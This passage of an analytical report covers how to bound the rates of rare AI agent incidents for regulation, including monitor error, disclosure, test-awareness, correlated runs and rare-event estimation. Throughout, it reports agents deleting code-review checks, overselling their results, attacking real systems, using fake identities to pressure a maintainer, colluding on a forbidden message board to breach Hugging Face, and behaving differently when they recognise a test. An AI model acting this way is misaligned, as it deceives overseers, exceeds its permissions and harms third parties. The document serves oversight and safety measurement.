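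A 5% false-positive rate would produce about 7,000 false alarms in Anthropic's 141,006 runs, compared with six runs that involved real incidents. At five minutes per log, a person would need about 590 hours to check them. Three million runs would produce 150,000 false alarms, which would take seven person-years to check. That is far less than the 140 person-years needed to read every log, but the reviewers would have to stay alert while dismissing tens of thousands of harmless cases for each real one. If the monitor caught 80% of incidents and the reviewers recognised 90% of those, the combined recall would be 72%.

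Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not for finding nearly every case. Estimates of this kind correct the share of flagged runs for both kinds of error:

estimated rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

If an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 12.5% of runs, the estimated incident rate is (12.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 10%. This correction works well for common behaviour. But if incidents happen once in 100,000 runs, the auditor will flag 5.00075% of runs, and no one could measure the false-positive rate precisely enough to attribute the extra 0.00075% to incidents. For rare incidents, someone has to confirm each flagged case.

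Confirming cases can also be expensive. METR used AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and more than a million message fragments from the Hugging Face incident. Hall and Thompson report that this cost roughly $400,000 in computing, or about $300 per transcript. These transcripts were unusually long, so ordinary ones would cost less. METR also warned that its main analysis model often accepted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. A judge with this weakness might have excused Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation.

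False alarms also affect what a company does with a flagged case. Diario TI reports that they prevent OpenAI from alerting its staff around the clock about every kind of work. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's monitoring system can pause a customer's conversation with a model but does not routinely send flagged cases to the company's reviewers. OpenAI may therefore never confirm some incidents that happen after release, even when its software has flagged them.

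### What published cases reveal about frequency

Outsiders usually know only about the incidents that a company chooses to disclose. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. It warned that the reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The reports covered particular cases and gave no exposure, so nobody could calculate a rate from them.

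Even the number of cases is ambiguous. One of the six reports concerns a model that edited the summaries it used to continue its own work, and OpenAI had found 27 instances of this, according to ITPro. Counting instances instead of reports raises the total from six to at least 32.

The difference was much larger in another episode from the spring. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, where outside researchers later found about 17,000 posts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this the "wiki incident", in the singular.

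OpenAI knew about the wiki but disclosed it only after others had. The company said that it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. Both could be sensible reasons for a company not to tell the public, but the second does not justify leaving the event out of a count, because a repeat of a known failure is still an incident.

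Delays in reporting also tend to make an outsider's count for the last few months too low. One of the six cases dated from October 2025, eleven months before OpenAI described it. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag a possible case, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

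US nuclear operators have less discretion. Federal regulations list the kinds of event that they must report to the NRC, even if nobody was hurt. The list includes the unplanned activation of certain safety systems, and operators usually have 60 days to report an event after discovering it. In aviation, pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalise an unintentional violation that the pilot reports within ten days. A similar arrangement for AI would combine a fixed list of events with protection for employees who report them.

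### When approval depends on the count

A rule that compares the upper bound with a threshold can reward a developer for having a poor monitor. Suppose the threshold is one incident in a million runs and an agent's true rate is twice that. Over 3 million runs, the agent will cause six incidents on average, and it will pass if the monitor detects none of them, which has probability e^(−6r), where r is the monitor's recall. If the regulator instead makes the developer divide the bound by r, the developer needs 3 million / r runs with no detected incidents to pass.

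| Recall | Chance of passing without a correction | Clean runs needed with the correction | Chance of passing with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 3.3 million | 0.25% |
| 50% | 5% | 6 million | 0.25% |
| 20% | 30% | 15 million | 0.25% |
| 10% | 55% | 30 million | 0.25% |

Without the correction, a developer can raise an unacceptable agent's chance of passing from less than 1% to more than 50% by using a worse monitor. The correction removes this advantage, and a worse monitor then makes the test longer, so the developer has a reason to improve the monitor.

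The developer would then benefit from overstating its recall. To prevent this, the regulator could have an outside organisation plant the test incidents without telling the developer which runs contain them. It could also have outsiders decide which real cases count, as the FDA recommended independent committees do for diabetes trials.

Anthropic searched its records and published the results when no licence depended on the count, and it encouraged other companies to do the same. Under a threshold of 3 × 10⁻⁵, it would have lost its approval because of the same search. A regulator that wants companies to keep searching could make reporting an incident cheaper than hiding it. At $1 per run, a test that allows one incident costs about $1.74 million more than a test that allows none. If outsiders would discover only one hidden incident in ten, the penalty for hiding one would have to exceed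 $17.4 million for reporting to be cheaper. The penalty would have to be higher still if reporting also delayed the product's release.

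## Do past runs represent future use?

Even a complete count of incidents covers only certain versions, tasks and settings of an agent. An upper confidence bound applies to future use only if that use resembles the recorded runs, a property called representativeness. The standard formulas also assume that the runs are independent. Recent records of AI agents give reasons to doubt both assumptions.

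### One behaviour in two groups of users

In August 2026 Transluce, an AI research organisation, measured how often coding agents weaken the checks on their own work without permission, which it calls monitor evasion. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers about 8,600 real sessions. Some came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents, and the rest from Transluce's own use of them. An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, read each session and marked a case as severe if the misbehaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into a live product. In one session, an automatic check blocked an agent from making changes directly, so the agent deleted the check's trigger.

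The judge also looked for overselling, in which an agent claims more success than the evidence supports.

| Behaviour | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Any monitor evasion | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Any overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |

Even if the 0.0% figure is one case rounded down, the 95% upper bound for Transluce's own sessions would be 4.74/3,671, or 0.13%. A company that correctly calculated this bound from only its own staff's sessions could therefore have met a threshold of 0.2%, although the rate among public users was more than nine times as high.

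Part of the difference may come from the users' working habits. Many sessions have no review process for an agent to evade. One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's instructions included explicit rules for code review. Without those 41 sessions, the public rate would be about 1.1%. The models and tasks also varied, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference mattered most.

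### Correcting for a different mix of tasks

A developer who knows how future use will differ from the test can adjust the bound. Suppose that a condition i, such as the presence of review rules, applies to a share qᵢ of the test runs and a share uᵢ of future runs, and that incidents happen under it with probability pᵢ. After n clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the average rate in the test is

q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … ≤ 3/n.

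The average rate in future use is u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + …, which can exceed the test average by no more than the largest ratio of uᵢ to qᵢ. The bound for future use is therefore

(3/n) × the largest value of uᵢ/qᵢ.

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 clean runs, and review rules are involved in 1% of those runs but 20% of its future sessions. The largest ratio of future share to past share is then 20, so the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.6%. In the worst case that fits the record, every incident happens in sessions with review rules, and the developer tested only 100 of those.

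If a condition never came up in testing, its q is zero and the ratio is infinite. No number of clean runs under other conditions can then bound the incident rate under the untested condition.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, recorded a much higher incident rate in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the internet against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

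Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% upper bound of about 14%. Neither figure applies to ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to prevent cyber misuse, and the agents' task was to attack a simulated network. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without exceeding the task's scope, although agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions.

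The 8.2% rate also doesn't describe any single model well. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of 43 (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one out of 35, and the other five models had none in 44 runs combined.

Suppose a developer added AISI's results, ten incidents in 122 runs, to a million incident-free ordinary sessions. The upper bound for the combined data would be 17 incidents per million runs. That is almost six times the bound for the ordinary sessions alone, but only about 1/8,000 of the bound for AISI's runs. The developer could lower the combined bound at will by adding more ordinary sessions.

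AISI's runs could support a claim about ordinary use if someone knew how often ordinary use reproduces the conditions of those runs. If one session in 100,000 did, and 14% of those sessions led to an incident, that would add 1.4 incidents per million sessions. But nobody has measured that share, and AISI warns that it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

### Agents that recognise a test

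A developer can copy the tasks and tools of ordinary use exactly and still get a misleading result if the agent recognises the test. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about how people grade or oversee it "metagaming" when the scenario does not mention grading or oversight. OpenAI found that metagaming increased during some reinforcement learning of its o3 and later models. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests.

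Agents may behave better when they know someone is testing them. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of its tests and never causes an incident in those. Only the other 10% provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so 3 million clean runs count as only 300,000, and the upper bound on its incident rate in ordinary use is one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. If the agent recognises every test, the runs provide no bound on that rate.

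In *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, OpenAI reports the opposite pattern, with models that had high rates of metagaming respecting warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on how a model interprets the test's purpose. For example, a model might treat a warning as part of a puzzle it is supposed to solve.

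Anthropic built a simulated copy of the incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. According to Anthropic, two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in the simulation only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so they might behave better on the real internet. But during the original incident, Mythos 5 had also said that its environment was simulated, when it was in fact real.

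Anthropic then reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but acted much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had suggested that its models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It now thinks it trusted the models' stated beliefs too much. A developer therefore cannot correct a test result just by removing the runs in which the agent mentions a test.

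In OpenAI's study, models that scored better in the test also tended to behave better in production. Such a test can help a company choose between two models even if the rates it produces are wrong, but a threshold requires an accurate rate. If a developer could show that incidents are at most k times as common in production as in tests, it could multiply the bound by k. To estimate k, it would need to observe incidents in both settings, which is feasible for ignored warnings but not for events that happen once in a million runs. The value of k may also change with each model, because an environment that seems realistic to one generation may be easy for the next to recognize as a test.

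### What an earlier version's record is worth

Developers often replace the model behind an agent and add tools and safeguards between replacements. Field data show how behaviour can shift over time. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 software projects. They counted an episode of misalignment whenever a developer visibly objected to or corrected what an agent had done. About 5,800 of the sessions came from SWE-chat, so their findings and Transluce's rest partly on the same data.

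Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate fell each month by about eight episodes per 1,000 user messages. Over the same period, violations of a developer's explicit constraints and agents' inaccurate reports about their own work made up a growing share of episodes. An old record can therefore overstate how often agents go wrong while understating the proportion of failures that matter most for safety. If the overall rate halves while constraint violations grow from 30% to 45% of episodes, the rate of violations falls by only a quarter.

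Some of the overall decline may be due to more command-line use rather than better agents. Command-line sessions, which were more common in later months, had 0.051 episodes per message, compared with 0.132 in code editors. The developers had all chosen to publish their logs, and the count leaves out any mistake that a developer fixed without comment. Most episodes were also mild. Only 11 of the 16,118 caused hard-to-reverse damage to a system, which is too few to show a trend in serious incidents.

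Newer models are not always safer. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, had generally declined across its released models, but Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of this and related behaviours. A developer who extrapolated from earlier models would probably have underestimated the danger.

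AISI's results show that another model's record can be misleading. The 44 clean runs by the five other models give an upper bound of 6.6% on their incident rate, less than a third of the rate AISI observed for Mythos 5. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

How much the old runs still count depends on what has changed since. If a developer removes an agent's internet access, the old runs still give a valid bound on attacks over the internet, because the change can only make those attacks rarer. If the developer adds a payment tool, the old runs provide no evidence about unauthorised payments but may still be relevant to file deletion. A new model can change the agent's behaviour on every task, so the developer could give the old runs less weight, as in a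 Bayesian analysis.

### One fault behind many incidents

Representative runs can still give a misleading bound if they are not independent. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, bringing the total to seven runs in which its models had entered real systems. All seven took place in tests built by the same outside partner, and in each, a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

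The misconfiguration was a common cause of all seven incidents. To estimate how often such incidents will happen, a developer needs to know how often someone leaves a test environment open. Thousands more runs in the same few environments would provide little evidence about that. Suppose a developer works with ten partners and finds that one has left a connection open. The 95% upper bound on the share of partners who make this mistake is 39%, however many runs each partner carried out.

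Agents can also affect one another directly. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them, so misbehaviour in one run made it more likely in the next.

The breach of Hugging Face in July was an extreme case. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack after exchanging messages on a board they were not supposed to have. Their actions were parts of one event. When one event has been observed, the 95% upper bound on the expected number of events in another period of the same length is 4.74. If each involved 700 agents, the expected number of agents joining an attack could be as high as 3,300. Counting the 700 agents as independent incidents would give an upper bound of only about 745.

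### How much correlated runs are worth

Common causes distort a clean record as well. Suppose that an agent completes 100,000 runs without an incident, spread evenly over 50 test environments. If the runs are independent, the 95% upper bound is

3/100,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁵ per run.

Now suppose that the environment decides the outcome, so that either every run in it produces an incident or none does. The developer has then made only 50 independent observations, and the upper bound on the share of dangerous environments is

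1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%.

The agent's chance of causing an incident in a new environment could therefore be as high as 5.8%, almost 2,000 times the first figure. Another million runs in the same 50 environments would not lower the 5.8% figure.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. For these, the correction that Kaur applies to grouped tasks gives an effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative:

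n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number in each environment, and ρ is the correlation between two runs in the same environment. When incidents are rare, ρ is close to the chance that a second run in an environment produces an incident if the first one did. With 100,000 runs, 2,000 in each environment, the formula gives these results.

| Correlation (ρ) | Effective number of runs | 95% upper bound |
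|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 0.001 | 33,000 | 0.009% |
| 0.01 | 4,800 | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the bound about twentyfold, because each environment contains so many runs. If the same number of runs were spread over 10,000 environments, each would have ten, and the same correlation would raise the bound by only 9%. Developers can therefore lower the bound more by adding new environments than by adding runs in old ones.

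A developer cannot estimate the correlation from a clean record, because every run had the same outcome, and has to use something more common, such as minor failures. Tang and colleagues found that if one session in a project contained misalignment, the next had a 51.9% chance of containing it too, compared with 33.6% otherwise. The difference, 0.183, is a rough estimate of the correlation between neighbouring sessions. If it held for every pair of sessions in the same project, and each project had the average of about 12.6 sessions, the 20,574 sessions would be equivalent to about 6,600 independent ones. Serious incidents may be more or less closely correlated than these mostly minor ones.

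### Drawing tests from real use

Some of these problems shrink if a developer draws its tests from real use. OpenAI does this with a method called deployment simulation. OpenAI takes conversations from an existing product, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them from the same point. For agents, a second language model imitates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the code and a record of the original session.

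OpenAI tested the method by registering predictions of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour after release. Thirteen kinds changed in frequency by a factor of more than 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of them, compared with seven for tests using deliberately difficult prompts. The realistic context also seems to make models much less likely to suspect a test, although mistakes in a simulated tool's responses can still reveal the test.

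Registering the predictions lets others check whether a test result carries over to real use. But OpenAI says the method represents only risks above a certain prevalence in current traffic. Current traffic also reflects what people do with the existing product. If the new agent can make payments and the old one could not, the old conversations will contain no attempts to use it for payments. The choice of users matters too, as the difference between Transluce's own sessions and the public ones shows. OpenAI likewise warns that its internal monitoring reflects the way its researchers work.

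### Setting a bound for each condition

A developer could instead calculate a separate bound for each important condition, such as internet access or the absence of a human reviewer. AISI's runs would then count as evidence about cyber tasks with the filters off, and a regulator could refuse approval for that use while allowing others. If the mix of uses changed, the developer could recalculate the overall bound without repeating every test.

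As with the eight situations that Herd and colleagues describe, each condition needs its own clean runs. For 20 conditions and a threshold of one in a million, that is 60 million runs in total. If the regulator wanted 95% confidence that all 20 bounds were correct, it could allow each only a 0.25% chance of error, and the total would rise to about 120 million. The regulator could set looser limits for rare conditions, which contribute little to the overall rate, but those limits would be safe only while the conditions stayed rare.

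The developer also has to know which conditions matter. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within its scope. It has since added such a test, but it considers building evaluations that represent a model's behaviour in use to be an open research problem. A regulator can limit approval to conditions that the developer has tested, but an agent may encounter a new combination of conditions without anyone noticing.

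### Collecting new evidence after a change

Regulators could require new evidence whenever a developer makes a material change, such as adding a tool or replacing the model. Some of this evidence can come from inspection. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision and confirm that the task has a solution. Anthropic had earlier frozen changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and reinstated those only after repairs.

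Inspection works well against common causes, because one check of an environment's network settings covers every run in it. In the example with 50 environments, 50 checks could reveal an open connection that 100,000 clean runs might miss because no agent happened to try it. But an inspector can look only for known kinds of fault, so the developer would still need to count incidents.

The more people use the agent, the faster a developer can build a new record. With a billion sessions a year, it would take just over a day to collect 3 million. With 10 million sessions a year, it would take almost four months, and the developer might replace the model before then. The developer would have this evidence only after release.

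A regulator could exempt small updates, but their effects can add up. If ten updates each raise the incident rate by 20%, the final rate is more than six times the original. The developer should therefore compare each update with the last version that went through full testing, rather than with the previous version.

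## Can rates too low to observe be estimated?

A large AI company could perhaps afford to test directly for a rate of one incident in ten million runs, but not for rates far below that. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a paper about robots and driverless vehicles, describes a "curse of rarity", in which dangerous events are so rare that most data contain little information about them. Several methods are meant to estimate such rates without waiting for incidents. Each relies on an assumption in place of the missing data, and a developer who uses the method has to defend that assumption in the safety case.

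### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that it nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They measure this probability for a small set of queries and use the highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

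The forecasting method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It takes the ten highest scores, plots each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fits a straight line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives some reason to expect a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer queries.

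On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor, which is 0.7 in this invented example.

| Riskiest query out of | −ln p | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.09% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 0.7% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 3.2% | Forecast |

Small measurement errors cause larger errors in the forecast the further the line is extended. If the riskiest query in 1,000 had a probability of 0.15% instead of 0.09%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would double to 6.4%.

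Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which they calculated from the model's output probabilities without sampling any answers.

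The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), so some misses must have been very large. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in as many as 500,000 queries, which is closer to an incident rate. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was a factor of about 20.

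In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a key term. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, but only fairly high probabilities can be measured with so few answers.

These forecasts are best estimates rather than upper confidence bounds. In the main test, they were too low 34% of the time, compared with at most 5% for a valid 95% upper bound. Multiplying every forecast by ten would make underestimates rarer, but 28% of the forecasts were too high or too low by more than a factor of ten. Jones and colleagues leave measures of uncertainty to later work.

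The method assumes that the line stays straight and that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. A developer can check the line by forecasting the results for a larger set of queries and then running them. Jones and colleagues checked sets at most a thousand times the size of the test set, while a popular model may answer billions of queries. If one user in ten million includes a phrase that switches off the model's refusals, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly not include it, and the line will not predict the failures it causes. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the mix of queries, and they warn that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

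### Making a rare output common

Importance sampling changes a system so that a rare event happens often, then corrects for the change. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to a query once in 10,000 attempts, and that an altered version gives one half the time. If every harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely from the altered version, the tester counts each one as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer. If 250 of 500 answers from the altered version are harmful, the estimate for the original model is

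(250 × 1/5,000) / 500 = 1 in 10,000.

More generally, each harmful answer counts as p/q, where p is its probability under the original model and q its probability under the altered one.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied the idea to the input instead of the model. They gave tiny language models, with one, two or four layers, random text of a given kind, such as fragments of Python code. The task was to estimate how often a model's top prediction would be a particular token (a word or part of one). They had already run about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind, so they knew the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would usually miss the token. The importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that made the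 token more likely.

Wu and Hilton compared these with a method that extrapolates from the model's activations, the internal values it computes on the way to an output. The method splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The method assumes the two parts vary independently.

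Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, but it depends on finding inputs that trigger the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen 256-bit hash, but the probability that a random input gives it is easy to estimate, at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. An agent that misbehaves only when it sees a secret password would pose the same problem, which is why Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that use activations.

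Importance sampling looked less reliable when Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested it in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Before comparing the methods, Wu and Hilton had adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and estimated their probability as zero. The activation method did not return zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

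Parulekar and Liu's own method, a form of multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of the sets of activations get part of the way towards producing the token, a tenth of those get further, and so on for nine stages, the probability of producing the token is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. At each stage, the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the rest and varies the copies at random. This requires a mathematical description of how the model's activations vary.

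The new estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. Some were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to a poor match between the description and the real activations. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the older activation method scored better. A regulator would also want to penalise underestimates heavily, since an underestimate could let a dangerous system pass.

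All these results concern single tokens from tiny models. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviour people worry about usually involves long outputs or a series of actions.

### Importance sampling on chat models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling on five publicly available chat models. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding to its activations a vector that made it less likely to refuse. They then sampled the unsafe versions' answers to 313 harmful requests and weighted those answers as above.

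They also sampled 10,000 answers per request from the original models to see how much an ordinary test misses. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times. Importance sampling matched the direct estimates with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. If the saving were the same for a rate of one in a million, 150,000 to 300,000 runs could replace 3 million.

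An estimate for one request can be a poor guide to similar ones. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make a harmful answer more likely. When a request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was five in a trillion. For a version that asked about ways to "belittle someone based on their gender", the estimate was 1.5 in 1,000, which is 300 million times higher. The lower figure depends entirely on the estimation method, because 10,000 direct samples are too few to check it.

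Importance sampling depends on the altered model producing every important kind of harm often enough for testers to see it. Suppose that the original model also gives a second kind of harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, and that the alteration does not make this kind any more common. A sample of 500 answers would miss it 61% of the time. In those cases, the tester would report a total rate of about one in 10,000, when the true rate was eleven times as high. The estimates would be correct on average over many repetitions, but most would be too low.

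The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside testers rarely have for commercial systems. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers, and suggest extending the method to conversations by simulating the user's replies. Each conversation would then be weighted by the product of the ratios for its turns. If the altered model is twice as likely as the original to take a step towards an incident in each of 20 turns, the resulting incident counts as about one millionth of an incident. A single incident in which the two models were equally likely to take every step would count as much as a million of those, so the estimate could depend almost entirely on whether the sample includes one.

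### Testing a task one stage at a time

An agent that fails at every stage of a dangerous task is very unlikely to complete the whole task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, an October preprint by Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), calculates how unlikely. Testers divide the task into milestones, place the agent in a prepared state before each one, and run it there several times. If the agent fails every time, the preprint calls the result a clean sheet.

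The preprint's example uses published results for two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models, which failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. If a model passes each milestone with probability p, the chance of 40 failures is (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting this to 2.5%, for 97.5% confidence, gives

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/40) = 8.8%.

The chance of passing all four milestones in a row is then 0.088⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵. If the four probabilities differ but fit the record equally well, the chance is lower. Supporting the same limit with complete runs of the task would take about 61,000 failed runs, compared with 40 short tests.

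An agent in use may try many times, and the risk then depends on what a failed attempt erases. Here an attempt means one try at one milestone, and the agent has a budget of B attempts. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. A streak of four can start in B − 3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most

(B − 3) × 6 × 10⁻⁵,

which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer calculation extends this to 185. But if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures in between. The chance is then about 0.8% after ten attempts and 1.2% after eleven, so the same 40 tests support a budget of only ten.

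The gap widens for larger budgets. To keep the chance of completing a four-milestone task below one in 10,000 across a million attempts, the developer would need about 1,200 failed tests if every failure erases all progress, but about 16 million if no failure erases any.

Agents often keep some of their progress. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. A developer could enforce a reset by wiping the agent's files and closing its accounts after each failure, but would need evidence that nothing survived.

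The calculation also assumes that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in use than in the tests, whatever has happened earlier in the run. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the tests do not check it. It could be false if success at different milestones has a shared cause. Suppose the agent chooses a strategy that gets it past every milestone in 8.8% of runs, and passes none in the rest. Separate tests would show an 8.8% success rate at each milestone, but the chance of completing the task would also be 8.8%, almost 1,500 times the calculated limit.

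There is some evidence that this matters. A 2024 study by Højmark and others found that milestone-based estimates can be too low. Developers can test part of the assumption by running the agent from the beginning and comparing its success rates with those from the prepared states. But they will get few or no observations for the later milestones, since the agent rarely reaches them.

The certificate also assumes that no other route leads to the goal, and it requires that the agent never succeeded at the milestones tested. It therefore suits agents still far from completing a task. A more capable agent might pass several milestones easily and leave only one that it always fails. The developer would then have to test that milestone about as many times as direct testing would require.

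### Counting near misses

Accidents that need several failures at once leave traces when only some of the failures occur. Take the reactor from the fault-tree example, which loses grid power once in 20 years and has two emergency generators and a backup pump. Among 100 such reactors, the generators and the pump would all fail after a loss of power about once in 2,900 years. But at least one generator would fail after a loss of power about once in five years. When that happens, the chance that the other generator fails too is about 3.4%, and the chance that the pump then fails is 5%. The expected number of accidents per year is therefore

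0.2 × 0.034 × 0.05 = 3.4 × 10⁻⁴,

which agrees with the fault tree. Engineers can observe the near misses, often called precursors, within a few decades and use them to check the model's assumptions. US nuclear operators already have to report some events of this kind.

For an AI agent, a precursor could be an attempt to leave its sandbox that the sandbox blocks. Suppose a developer finds 30 blocked attempts and no escapes in 3 million runs. At 97.5% confidence, the upper bound on the rate of attempts is 42.8 in 3 million, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per run. If testers also tell the agent to escape 300 times and it never succeeds, the upper bound on its chance of success is 1.2% at the same confidence. Multiplying the two bounds gives

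1.4 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.012 = 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per run

at 95% confidence overall. The 3 million runs alone would support a bound of only one in a million, about six times higher.

This calculation is valid only if every escape begins with the kind of attempt that testers measured. Anthropic's incidents did not begin that way. The open internet connection left the models with no barrier to get past, so counting blocked attempts would have given no warning. The developer has to add a separate bound for incidents that can happen without such an attempt, and that bound may be the larger of the two.

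The chance that a precursor leads to an incident must also be no higher in use than in tests. Suppose that one sandbox in 1,000 has a gap. If testers order the agent to escape from randomly chosen sandboxes, it will rarely succeed. In ordinary use, the agent might look for gaps first and try to escape only when it finds one. The log would then contain few blocked attempts, and most attempts would succeed.

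A change of model can also alter the relationship between precursors and incidents. If a new model makes half as many attempts but each is ten times as likely to succeed, incidents rise fivefold even though near misses fall. The developer should therefore repeat the escape tests for every new model. Monitors must also detect a known share of precursors, as they must for incidents.

Developers can use minor failures as precursors if they have enough data on how often those failures become serious. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, 11 of 16,118 episodes of misalignment caused damage that was hard to reverse. The 95% upper bound on that share is about 0.11%. A developer with similar users could multiply its own rate of minor episodes by this figure. But violations of explicit constraints made up a growing share of the episodes in the study, so a figure from older sessions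 could be too low for a new agent.

### Proving part of a program safe

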